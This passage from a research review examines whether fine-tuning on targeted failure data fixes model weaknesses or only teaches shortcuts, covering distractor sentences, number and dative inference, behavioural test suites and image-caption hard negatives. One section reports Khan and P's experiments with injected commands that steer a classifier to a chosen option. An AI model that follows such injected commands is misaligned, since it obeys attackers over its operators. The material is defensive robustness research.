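4. Paid workers correct the grammar, and other workers discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

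AddSent can have up to five usable sentences for each question. It tries each one at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models they studied most closely gave a wrong answer to a question they had previously got right, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

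Part of the drop on AddSent comes from keeping the worst of several attempts. People also lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but only 3.4 on a version that adds one of the approved sentences at random. BiDAF's score fell from 75.5 to 34.3 on AddSent and to 45.7 on the random version, so most of its loss did not come from keeping the worst attempt.

Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF from scratch on the original questions plus copies with a distractor from the first three steps. It scored 70.4 F1 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for a model trained on the original questions alone, and 75.1 on ordinary questions, compared with 75.8. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average would have risen from 55 to 73. Yet the gain shrank to about five points when the test used different fake answers and put the distractor first. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*,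 Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) shuffle the sentences to check for the same reliance on the distractor's position.

BiDAF lost much less ordinary accuracy here than it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who continued its training on altered passages alone. Keeping ordinary questions in the training data may have protected it. The two experiments also differed in the number of altered passages and in whether training started from scratch, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

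### What still holds for newer models

ESIM, BiDAF and the other models tested in 2019 came before researchers began to fine-tune large pretrained language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model can learn from 100 examples. But newer models have shown the same trade-offs.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-large on InfoTabS, an NLI dataset whose premises are tables of facts from Wikipedia. They altered details of the hypotheses, such as names and dates, which sometimes changed the correct label. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on 100 altered pairs. Fine-tuning on 300 pairs gave almost the same results.

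| Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| Altered test pairs whose label changed | 51.5% | 57.9% |
| Altered test pairs whose label stayed the same | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Unaltered originals of the altered test pairs | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| Altered pairs from the original training set whose label changed | 53.9% | 79.3% |

The model gained 25 points on label-changing alterations of pairs from its original training set, but only six on label-changing alterations of new pairs. It also did worse on alterations that did not change the label, so some of the six-point gain may come from the model changing its answer more often, whether or not it should.

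The loss on the ordinary test set probably occurred because the altered data contained no neutral pairs. Gupta and colleagues left these out because they were hard to produce automatically. Accuracy fell by less than a point on the originals of the altered test pairs, which are all entailments or contradictions. If those originals are typical and a third of the ordinary test set is neutral (as it is across the study's development and test sets), accuracy on neutral pairs must have fallen by about 20 points to produce the overall loss. The model may have learned to answer "neutral" less often. A few neutral pairs in the fine-tuning data might have prevented most of the loss.

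That explanation doesn't cover their second experiment, which used tables edited so that they no longer matched the real world. After fine-tuning on 300 examples, accuracy rose from 44.0 to 52.1% on test pairs whose label had changed and from 69.7 to 74.2% on those whose label had not. Gains in both groups look more like a repair, though 52% is close to what guessing between two labels would give. But accuracy fell by more than six points on the original entailments and contradictions, and the ordinary test score fell from 74.9 to 67.3%.

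Fine-tuning can make a reasoning model worse at the task it targets. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a purpose-built set of questions with distracting material, then tested it on 11 benchmarks with the same kinds of distraction. Its average score fell from 35.7 to 21.2 when the distraction was an irrelevant document, from 34.8 to 21.7 when it was an irrelevant chat, and from 24.6 to 16.7 when it was a misleading passage written to resemble the question. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning that rewarded finding the helpful information as well as answering correctly instead raised the score with misleading passages to 33.4, so the training method mattered as well as the examples.

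The results for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also show how an average can mislead. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score with irrelevant documents and chats but raised it from 6.3 to 14.7 with misleading passages. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The model's lowest score, on a simulated retail service task, rose from 0.8 to 3.9, which alone would have produced the whole increase in the mean. Some scores on the other ten benchmarks rose and others fell. The model gained 35 points on each of two tests of its attitudes towards itself, but fell from 26.0 to 17.0 and from 8.1 to 7.1 on two tests that require combining facts from several passages.

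Yoon and colleagues also designed a training objective for negation that requires a larger shift in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer. It reduced negation failures and damaged general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

### Matched controls

None of the results above comes from a comparison with a matched control. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came close to that design in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They trained several copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 30,000 computer-generated math problems each. One copy's training problems contained no irrelevant information, and the others' contained varying amounts. The table gives the share of test problems, equal in length to the training problems, that each copy solved with every step correct.

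| Training problems | Test problems with irrelevant information | Clean test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| A little irrelevant information | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| A medium amount | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| A lot | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| A mixture of amounts | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Training with a lot of irrelevant information closed about 90% of the gap without lowering accuracy on clean problems. The copy trained on clean problems was given just as many, so extra training can't account for the gain. This is good evidence that targeted training can fix a failure, at least on problems from the same generator. The gain was much smaller on problems longer than any in training, where accuracy with irrelevant information rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%.

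Training with a little irrelevant information improved accuracy on the target slice but lowered it by nearly 15 points on clean problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. They don't explain why mild distractors would hurt accuracy on clean problems. Their tables also don't report variation between training runs, so the ranking of the training sets is less certain than the large gain over clean training.

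*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, November 2026) applied a matched control to several kinds of attack on Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages. Khan and P fine-tuned each version of Laya on 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. For the control, the extra examples were plain copies of existing ones. For the other versions, they were the same 761 examples with an attack added. All versions used the same training recipe and random seed.

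Khan and P measured an attack's success on items that both the control and the treated model answered correctly without the attack. For attacks that promote a particular option, success is the share of those items on which the model switches to that option. For character noise and irrelevant text, it is the share of those items the model then gets wrong. The table gives changes relative to the control, in percentage points, with 95% intervals where reported.

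| Attack in the 761 extra examples | Success of the same attack | Success of new kinds of attack sentence | Success of new character tricks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to choose an option | −22.1 | −30.0 (−32.7 to −27.5) | −2.2 (−3.3 to −1.0) | 0.0 (−1.9 to +1.9) |
| Text that names an option as the answer | −19.2 | −29.1 (−32.0 to −26.5) | −1.0 (−2.2 to +0.2) | −1.8 (−4.2 to +0.5) |
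| Character noise, such as typos | −5.8 | −4.5 (−6.1 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−5.0 to −2.6) | −0.7 (−3.0 to +1.6) |
| Irrelevant text | −8.9 | −15.8 (−17.7 to −13.9) | −1.8 (−3.0 to −0.6) | −1.2 (−3.7 to +1.1) |

Laya's accuracy on unattacked items rose from 74.7% to about 88% after fine-tuning with character-noise examples. The control, which was fine-tuned without those examples, reached 88.9%, so they contributed nothing to the rise. They lowered the success rate of character noise by only 5.8 points. Without the control, the higher accuracy would have made the training on character noise look like a success.

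They also made a new kind of irrelevant text 6.2 points more damaging than it was to the control (interval 4.1 to 8.4). The change for character noise and the original kind of irrelevant text taken together was −1.2 points (interval −2.5 to +0.1). Since character noise alone improved by 5.8 points, the original irrelevant text must have become more damaging too.

Character noise may be hard to fix because the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and altered characters produce more tokens and more unusual ones. Khan and P found that the damage from such edits rose almost in step with the number of tokens. Seven years earlier, a small amount of fine-tuning had also done little to fix errors on misspelled words.

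The results were very different for attack sentences. The new kinds succeeded on 60.7% of items for the released model, about 34% for the control and about 4% after training on commands. Without the control, the whole fall of some 56 points would have seemed to come from the extra examples. Measured against the control, they account for about 30 points, and the rest comes from the shared training data, which already included 109 examples with attack sentences. A gain of 30 points is still large, and it extends to wordings the model had not seen. Khan and P had predicted that training on one kind of attack would help little with others, and they report that this prediction failed.

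These results come from one model and test items that language models wrote and labeled. Khan and P trained each version once, so the intervals account only for the choice of test items. When they repeated an earlier fine-tuning run with a second seed, attack success differed by 1.1 points on average across 13 kinds of attack. The 5.8-point improvement on character noise is therefore probably real, but several of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

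The success rates are also averages over fixed attacks, but a real attacker could try several. For a model trained on all four kinds of attack together, the average new attack succeeded on about 5% of items. When Khan and P took the most effective of 34 new attacks for each item, the success rate was 58%.

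## Experiments that retest on new forms of the same failure

A shortcut can work on held-out items from the same challenge set, so several groups have retested fine-tuned models on items that involve the same failure but differ from the fine-tuning data in a chosen way.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, designed a test of this kind to check inoculation. They took a BERT model trained on MultiNLI and tried to teach it two kinds of inference it handled badly.

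### Datives and numbers

One kind was the dative alternation, the choice in English between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". If some allies "have promised to lend Italy some of their land", they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy. The hypothesis that they "have promised to lend Italy" makes Italy the thing being lent, and the dataset labels it a contradiction. The other kind was comparing numbers. A marriage that lasted "more than 7 years" also lasted more than 2 years, did not last less than 5, and may or may not have lasted 8.

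Rozen and colleagues took suitable premises from MultiNLI and blanked out at least four stretches of text in each. Paid workers wrote six replacements of roughly the original length for each blank, and every combination of replacements became a new premise with the same structure. A program then wrote hypotheses that differed from the premise only in the dative or the number. This produced 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 number pairs from 30. The researchers could then change one property between training and test, such as the verb or the range of numbers, and hold the others fixed.

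Before this training, BERT scored 84.7% on MultiNLI. On the dative pairs, it correctly labeled 99.9% of the entailments but only 2.3% of the contradictions, because it nearly always answered "entailment" when two sentences shared most of their words. On the number pairs, it correctly labeled 50.3% of the entailments, 1.7% of the neutral pairs and 55.3% of the contradictions.

Rozen and colleagues first repeated the inoculation experiment, using different templates for training and testing. Fine-tuning on 4,000 dative pairs raised accuracy on contradictions from near zero to about 90% and lowered the MultiNLI score by about 2%. Fine-tuning on number pairs took at least 10,000 examples. It reached nearly perfect accuracy after 100,000 and lowered the MultiNLI score by up to 6.5%. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, both results would mean that MultiNLI lacked such examples and that the model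 could learn from them.

The results on the controlled splits were less straightforward. In these splits, "simple" sentences have fewer than 16 words, while "complex" ones have more than 25 and place the dative or number deeper in the syntactic structure.

| Inference | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | Simple sentences | Complex sentences | Worse than after training on complex sentences |
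| Dative | Complex sentences | Simple sentences | Good |
| Dative | One set of verbs | Other verbs | Almost as good as with the same verbs |
| Numbers | Simpler sentences | More complex sentences | Within 3.2 points of the reverse case after 3,000 examples |
| Numbers | Numbers from 30 to 49 | Numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 | Below 70% after 20,000 examples, and no longer rising |

An accuracy just below 70% may not show partial success, because a model could come close to it without comparing any numbers. It could use a rule based only on the phrases "more than" and "less than". The rule predicts "entailment" if both sentences contain the same phrase, or if only the hypothesis contains one. It predicts "neutral" if the premise contains a phrase and the hypothesis has the opposite one or none, and "contradiction" if neither sentence has one. The templates produce 4 entailments, 6 neutral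 pairs and 12 contradictions. The rule correctly labels all 4 entailments, 4 of the neutral pairs and at least 2 of the contradictions, which gives an accuracy of at least about 61% on a test with equal numbers of each label.

Rozen and colleagues suspect that, within the training range, BERT mostly memorized which number in a pair was larger. The 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so each pair would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

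BERT closed the performance gap on familiar numbers but still could not compare unfamiliar ones, so closing the gap did not show that it had learned to compare numbers. This undermines the conclusion that BERT failed only because MultiNLI lacked the relevant examples. That conclusion assumes that a model that closes the gap has learned the ability.

Rozen and colleagues conclude that the model has an inherent weakness, but their evidence does not fully support this. Their earlier run used numbers from 2 to 999, which form nearly a million ordered pairs. A training set of 100,000 examples could cover at most about a tenth of those pairs, yet BERT became nearly perfect, so it cannot have relied on remembered pairs alone. Perhaps it learned each number's rank individually, without learning a rule that extends to numbers outside the training data. That would explain both results. If so, a developer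 could fix the failure for any range that the training data covers, but it would remain outside that range.

Newer models also have trouble outside the range of their training. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on math problems with two to seven reasoning steps and tested it on problems with up to 22, its performance dropped sharply on those with more than seven.

### Distractors in a new place

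After Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on AddSent examples, its F1 rose by more than 35 points on AddSent, but only from 34.3 to 39.2 on a variant that put the distractor sentence first instead of last and used new fake answers. For a person, for example, the variant used "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Because the variant changed both the distractor's position and the fake answers, the test cannot show how much each mattered.

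Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two, using a stronger model related to BiDAF. They also built more varied training data. The distractor appears at a random point in the passage, and the fake answer can be any answer of the right type from the SQuAD training set. Adversarial examples made up 20% of both augmented training sets below. The scores are F1.

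| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor at random | First, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. So most of the failure to transfer came from the distractor's position. Training on varied data worked about equally well on every version of the test. But a developer who tested only on the original AddSent would have preferred the narrower training data, because the model trained on it scored 79.6 there, compared with 77.0 for the model trained on varied data.

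Wang and Bansal also trained models that differed only in where the distractor was placed in the training passages, so transfer can be measured as a share of the gain from training on the tested position. On passages with the distractor first, training with it last raised the score from 41.5 to 52.0, while training with it first raised the score to 79.8, so about 27% of the gain transferred. With the positions reversed, about 48% transferred. Training with random placement achieved more than 90% of the gain in both positions.

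The varied data did not fully teach the model to handle AddSent's antonym swaps, so Wang and Bansal added input features that marked synonyms and antonyms. These features barely helped after ordinary training (44.6 against 42.5 on AddSent), but with varied adversarial training they raised the AddSent score to 78.9 and brought the score on ordinary passages back to 84.5. A third of the remaining errors on AddSent were answers taken from the distractor, mostly where AddSent had swapped a name or had accidentally produced a sentence that did answer the question. Because every distractor in these tests came from the same basic procedure, the results show transfer to new positions and new fake answers but do not show whether the model would resist a misleading sentence that a person had written from scratch.

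### Holding out parts of a behavioural test suite

A behavioural test suite is a collection of small tests that each check one expected behaviour, such as ignoring a typo or understanding a negated statement. Its designers call each behaviour a functionality, or function, and group related functions into classes. The tests are convenient data for fine-tuning a model on the failures they find, but a suite can cover only some of the behaviours that matter, so the model might learn the tested functions and get worse at others.

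Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, estimated this risk by holding out parts of HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, to stand in for failures nobody had thought of. The suite has 3,728 short texts covering 29 functions in 11 classes. The researchers trained BERT on labelled tweets and then on HateCheck, leaving out one function, one class or one of the seven targeted groups at a time. They tested each model on the part left out and on ordinary tweets.

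Accuracy rose significantly on the held-out functions and groups. It did not change significantly on held-out classes (p = 0.72 and 0.17 for models that started from two different tweet datasets), and scores on ordinary tweets fell. Transfer to new groups was probably the easiest case because HateCheck uses the same templates for each group and changes only the group's name.

Some errors suggest what the models had learned instead. All the texts in HateCheck with unusual spelling, including those with spaces between letters, are hateful. One ordinary tweet asked for a scholarship in letters spaced out this way. The model gave a 98% probability that the tweet was not hateful before fine-tuning on HateCheck, and 1% afterwards.

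In a larger study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) applied the design to suites for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. It reports the harmonic mean of the suite's pass rate and the score on ordinary data. The pass rates in the table are approximate because they are derived from this mean. "Suite only" means that the last stage of training used only suite examples, and "mixed" means that it also used ordinary examples.

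| Task | Last stage of training | Ordinary test data | Functions seen in training | Held-out functions | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | No suite data | 91.7% | – | 61% | 61% |
| Sentiment | Suite only | 82.3% | 100% | 91% | 80% |
| Sentiment | Mixed | 90.8% | 97% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | No suite data | 91.3% | – | 63% | 63% |
| Paraphrase | Suite only | 89.4% | 98% | 72% | 66% |
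| Paraphrase | Mixed | 91.8% | 97% | 70% | 65% |
| Reading | No suite data | 84.6% | – | 56% | 56% |
| Reading | Suite only | 3.8% | 90% | 45% | 34% |
| Reading | Mixed | 83.4% | 97% | 58% | 51% |

Held-out scores differ widely, although pass rates on seen functions are at least 90% in every case. Testing only seen functions would therefore have made all three models look fixed. Sentiment models improved substantially even on classes absent from their training, while paraphrase models improved mainly on functions related to those in training. For reading comprehension, mixed training barely helped with held-out functions and lowered the pass rate on held-out classes.

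The reading model that scored 3.8% on ordinary questions had learned what Luz de Araujo and Roth call a degenerate solution. Some tests in the suite have a correct answer, but an invariance test requires only that the answer stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as a typo in the question, so a model that always answers with a full stop will pass. Some models answered both invariance tests and ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all, while still answering the tests that have correct answers almost perfectly. Of the eight training methods tried without ordinary data, five produced models that scored below 4% on ordinary questions, and the other three kept scores above 83%. The researchers had chosen the training settings by performance on the suite, which would not have exposed the collapse.

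A sentiment model failed similarly after training only on tests without fixed labels. It classified 95% of ordinary movie reviews as negative, although 47% were, and fewer than 1% of the suite's labelled texts, although 43% were. It had apparently learned to distinguish the two sources and assign nearly all texts from the same source the same label.

Holding out a single function can also reveal the opposite error. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are different questions. The paraphrase suite tests these as two functions with nearly identical templates. A model trained on only one can learn to give every such pair the same label and then fail the other completely. If training leaves out both, the model cannot learn that rule and can do better on them.

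*Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) used test suites without fine-tuning, by describing each expected behaviour in the prompt with rules such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". For GPT-3.5 on the paraphrase task, a prompt with worked examples and all the rules raised the combined score from 77.3 to 80.1. Leaving out the rule that applied to the item still gave 78.0, and leaving out every rule in its class gave 78.8. The gap between seen and unseen behaviours was much smaller than with fine-tuning, but so were the gains. On sentiment, the rules lowered the combined score from 91.3 to 89.4. Models with fewer than three billion parameters mostly got worse.

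### Fixes that carried over

The best evidence that targeted data can help beyond the examples in it comes from studies that took precautions against narrow learning. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, began by asking which failures more data could fix. They grouped validation items by the model's internal representation of them and picked out clusters with many errors. They then retrained the model with extra weight on half of each cluster and measured two quantities:

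generalization = accuracy on other items in the cluster after retraining − accuracy before

interference = accuracy on all validation items before retraining − accuracy after

A good target has high generalization and low interference. Measuring both helps reveal a shift towards one label. When the researchers formed clusters in which every sentiment item had the same label, generalization averaged 13 points, but interference averaged 19. The model had probably just learned to give that label more often.

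For the clusters that passed, GPT-3 suggested similar sentences and 12 people labelled them, spending about 90 minutes each. The researchers kept the sentences that the model labelled differently from the person, and mixed them with ordinary training data. On MultiNLI, simplified to two labels, average accuracy on ten weak clusters rose from 60.6 to 64.9%, and overall accuracy from 93.5 to 93.6%. On SST, a collection of movie reviews, accuracy on two weak clusters rose from 81.5 to 83.0%, and overall accuracy from 93.8 to 94.3%. These accuracies are averages over five runs.

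He and colleagues also fine-tuned on the same number of automatic paraphrases of the cluster items. This lowered accuracy on the MultiNLI clusters to 53.3% and overall accuracy to 86.5%, so the amount of targeted data cannot explain the success of the new sentences. The gains from the new sentences are modest, since the MultiNLI clusters average 88 items and four points is about four more correct answers in a typical cluster. The test items were also unseen members of the same clusters, not deliberately new forms of the failure.

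He and colleagues abandoned a third task, detecting duplicate questions on Quora, because all its clusters showed high interference. The labels were inconsistent. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. Cleaning this data would probably help more than adding to it. The reported gains come from failures that the screening had already selected as fixable, so a developer who skips that step should expect smaller gains.

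Adding more examples of one failure may not help. *ProbeLLM* (2026) presents a tool for finding language-model errors. Fine-tuning on the errors it found improved performance on an error-prone test set until the number of examples reached 150 to 200. With more examples, performance on that set slipped, while general scores held steady. Redundant examples may have pulled the model towards narrow patterns.

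More recent work shows transfer to data from other sources. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) further pretrained BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary text, with tasks such as predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. The resulting models did better than the originals on nine negation benchmarks, with gains of 1.8 to 9.1% on CondaQA, a large set of questions that require reasoning about negation. Because this training included no collection of known errors, the models could not have improved by learning the quirks of one. Training on two such tasks together did not always produce better results than training on one.

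Lee and colleagues built their training data from different questions, documents and chat histories than their benchmark and checked the two for overlap, so the gains from their reinforcement learning carried over to new sources. With misleading passages, rewarding Qwen3-4B only for correct answers achieved most of the gain (it averaged 31.5, against 33.4 with an extra reward for finding the helpful information). With irrelevant documents, the two rewards together raised the average from 35.7 to about 45. (The paper gives the average as 55.5, but its 11 individual scores have a harmonic mean of 44.6.) The model also filtered out more of the distracting material in its written reasoning, which suggests that it had not merely improved at the underlying tasks.

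Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to generate the misleading passages for training and testing, so a quirk of that procedure could have helped the model on both. The irrelevant documents and chats provide a cleaner test because they came from different collections for training and testing.

Khan and P report the strongest of these results against a matched control. Training their model on commands to choose an option also protected it from new kinds of attack sentence. But training on character noise did little for the same model, so good experimental practice does not guarantee a repair. The successful studies also differ from the failed ones in model, task and training method all at once. Wang and Bansal's comparison isolates the value of varied examples, and the 2023 suite experiments show that ordinary data can prevent a collapse. Most of the other differences have had no comparable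 test.

### What a transfer test must vary

A transfer test needs to change the features that could serve as shortcuts, and it is hard to know in advance which those are. Changing the verb made almost no difference to the dative model, but making the sentences more complex did. For numbers, sentence complexity hardly mattered and the numerical range was decisive. So a developer should first vary wording, structure and range separately, which helps to locate a shortcut. The developer should then test on items from another source that differ in several ways at once, since these may expose a shortcut the developer had not thought of.

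*Seirênes* (2026), a method that trains language models against distractions that evolve during training, uses a fairly broad test of this kind. The test includes competition math problems with altered structure and numbers, elementary word problems with irrelevant sentences, and multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics with added distractors. However, Gemini 3 Flash writes all the distractors for these tests, so they vary more in subject than in the source of their distractors.

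For the tests with distractors, *Seirênes* reports how much performance drops when the distractor is added. This separates resistance to distraction from general skill, but it can mislead if performance on clean questions also changes. For example, if a model scores 80% on clean questions and 60% with distractors before fine-tuning, then 62% and 60% afterward, the drop shrinks from 20 points to 2, even though the model answers no more of the distracting questions correctly. Reporting both scores avoids this problem.

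A low score on new forms can also mean that those forms are harder. Complex sentences may be difficult for a model even after it has trained on complex sentences. To check for this, Rozen and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the harder form and compared the two copies. The shares of transferred gain in Wang and Bansal's experiment come from the same kind of comparison. Without it, a developer cannot tell whether the fix failed to transfer or did transfer but the new test is difficult.

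A good result applies only to the forms tested. The test doesn't show how the model reaches its answers, so the model may still be using a shortcut that works equally well on the old and new items. A poor result may reflect narrow training data rather than the limits of the model, as BERT's success with numbers from 2 to 999 suggests. A developer who keeps adjusting a fix until it passes the transfer test needs to check it on another set of new forms.

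## Image-text models trained on near-miss captions

Fine-tuning can replace one error with its opposite, even in a model that passes a transfer test. The best-documented case is in models that match images with captions. Before fine-tuning, these models often miss small edits that make a caption false. After fine-tuning, some also give lower scores to edited captions that are still true.

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is the best-known image-text model. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the score of an image-caption pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In training, CLIP learns to score each matching pair in a batch above the mismatched ones. The captions in a batch usually describe very different scenes, so CLIP can find the right caption from the objects mentioned and ignore how the words fit together.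 Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a picture of a gray horse beside a man in a red shirt. CLIP models score the caption "a man in a gray shirt next to a red horse" above one that assigns the colors correctly.

The usual fix is to fine-tune the model on hard negatives, which are captions with a minimal edit that makes them false. For an image with a true caption c and a false edit n, one common loss is:

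loss = −log( e^s(c) / (e^s(c) + e^s(n)) ) = log( 1 + e^(s(n) − s(c)) )

Here s is the caption's score for that image. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any cue that widens the difference lowers the loss.

### A test that includes true edits

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested what models learn from this training. They gave each image three captions: the original, a hard negative (an edit that makes the caption false) from an existing benchmark, and a hard positive (an edit that keeps it true). For "brown grass", the hard negative is "blue grass" and the hard positive is "chestnut grass". For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative swaps the adjectives, while the hard positive only reverses the order of the two phrases. The test has 27,443 items with replaced words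 and 28,748 with swaps.

Most earlier benchmarks count an item as correct if the original caption outscores the false edit. Kamath and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which requires both the original caption and the true edit to outscore the false edit. The table gives results on both measures for the same version of CLIP before and after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Replacements, usual measure | Replacements, stricter measure | Swaps, usual measure | Swaps, stricter measure |
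|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP (false reorderings) | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| SVLC (false replacements) | 76.6% | 44.5% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| DAC-LLM (false replacements and extra descriptions) | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, false edits only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, true and false edits | 69.0% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 61.1% |
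| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

On replacements, DAC-LLM gained 26 points by the usual measure but only 2.1 by the stricter one, and SVLC fell below the original CLIP. Kamath and colleagues also report brittleness, the share of items on which exactly one of the two true captions outscores the false one, which was 23.2% for CLIP and 40.1% for DAC-LLM on replacements. These figures imply that DAC-LLM scored the true edit above the false edit on only about 50% of items, no better than guessing, compared with about 55% for CLIP.

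### Why detecting an edit is enough

Kamath and colleagues explain this by what the training data leaves out:

1. Every edited caption in the fine-tuning data is false.
2. The loss therefore pushes down the score of every edited caption that the model sees.
3. The model could achieve this by checking each edit against the image, but it could also learn to recognize captions that look edited and give them all low scores.
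4. A model that learns to recognize edits will mark down true edits too, and nothing in its training data penalizes it for doing so.

Careful data cleaning does not remove this shortcut. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) describes about two million false captions written by a language model that was told to avoid edits that preserve the original meaning. Such instructions help keep the labels correct, but they also exclude the examples that would teach the image-text model that some edits are harmless.

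The average scores on replacements fit this explanation. CLIP gave the original captions 0.234, the true edits 0.229 and the false edits 0.226. DAC-LLM gave them 0.160, 0.131 and 0.134, so its scores fell at least as much for true edits as for false ones. Some of the true edits are awkward, such as "ingesting woman" for "eating woman", and DAC-LLM may have learned to give ordinary wording higher scores rather than to detect edits. But awkward wording alone can't explain the drop, because CLIP's scores for the same edits barely fell.

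Kamath and colleagues also argue that oversensitivity transfers between kinds of edit, as it should if models learn to detect edits in general. Their evidence for this is weak. Five models trained on false replacements had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, and two of the five were below CLIP. Two models trained on false swaps or reorderings averaged 20.7% on replacements, below CLIP's 23.2%. The models may have learned to detect mainly the kinds of edit they were trained on.

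### Adding true edits to the training data

To test a remedy, Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write true edits of captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. They fine-tuned CLIP on 591,753 original captions, each with one true and one false edit, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on only the originals and false edits. Adding true edits lowered brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9% on replacements and from 25.1% to 22.9% on swaps. It also raised the stricter score by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps, but the model still scored far below people.

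The average gain on replacements was small, but results varied by type. The stricter score rose from 60.8 to 67.7% for attributes such as color and size, but fell from 52.6 to 51.9% for relations such as "next to". Llama 2's edits had mostly replaced objects and attributes, but adding more edits to relations made no significant difference.

Learning to accept true edits of one kind did little to help models accept the other kind. By the stricter measure, a model trained only on true and false swaps scored 51.6% on replacements, compared with 59.0% for a model trained on replacements. On swaps, the model trained on replacements scored 55.6%, compared with 61.9% for the one trained on swaps. A model trained on true edits without false ones learned the opposite shortcut, treating edits as irrelevant. On replacements, it chose the original caption over the false edit only 58.5% of the time, less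 often than CLIP.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at general image classification. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.3% for CLIP to 49.9% for the model trained on both kinds of edit. A model fine-tuned on the COCO captions without edits scored 53.2%, so ordinary fine-tuning probably caused most of the loss.

### Benchmarks that models can solve without the image

The swap results look more like a repair, since DAC-LLM gained 11.5 points by both measures. But many false swaps are implausible, such as "the open cat and the crouched door", and a model can reject them without using the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Vera, a language model that rates how plausible a statement is. On the benchmark that supplied the false swaps for Kamath and colleagues, Vera chose the true caption 82.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best of 17 CLIP models,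 which were given the images. The stricter measure has the same problem, because a true swap is about as plausible as the original, so a model can still pick out the false swap by its implausibility.

Hsieh and colleagues found the same flaw in nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, where either Vera or a grammar checker beat all 17 CLIP models. Simple programs had written the false captions, producing sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse".

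The researchers built SugarCrepe to remove these cues. ChatGPT wrote more fluent false captions, and people discarded any that were still true of the image. The researchers then dropped items until plausibility and grammar scores no longer predicted the answer, which left 7,512 items. To re-examine the earlier gains, they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with different kinds of falsely edited captions added, and compared it with a control fine-tuned on COCO captions alone.

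| False edits added to fine-tuning | Old-style test: control | Old-style test: with false edits | SugarCrepe: control | SugarCrepe: with false edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swaps | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Negations | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

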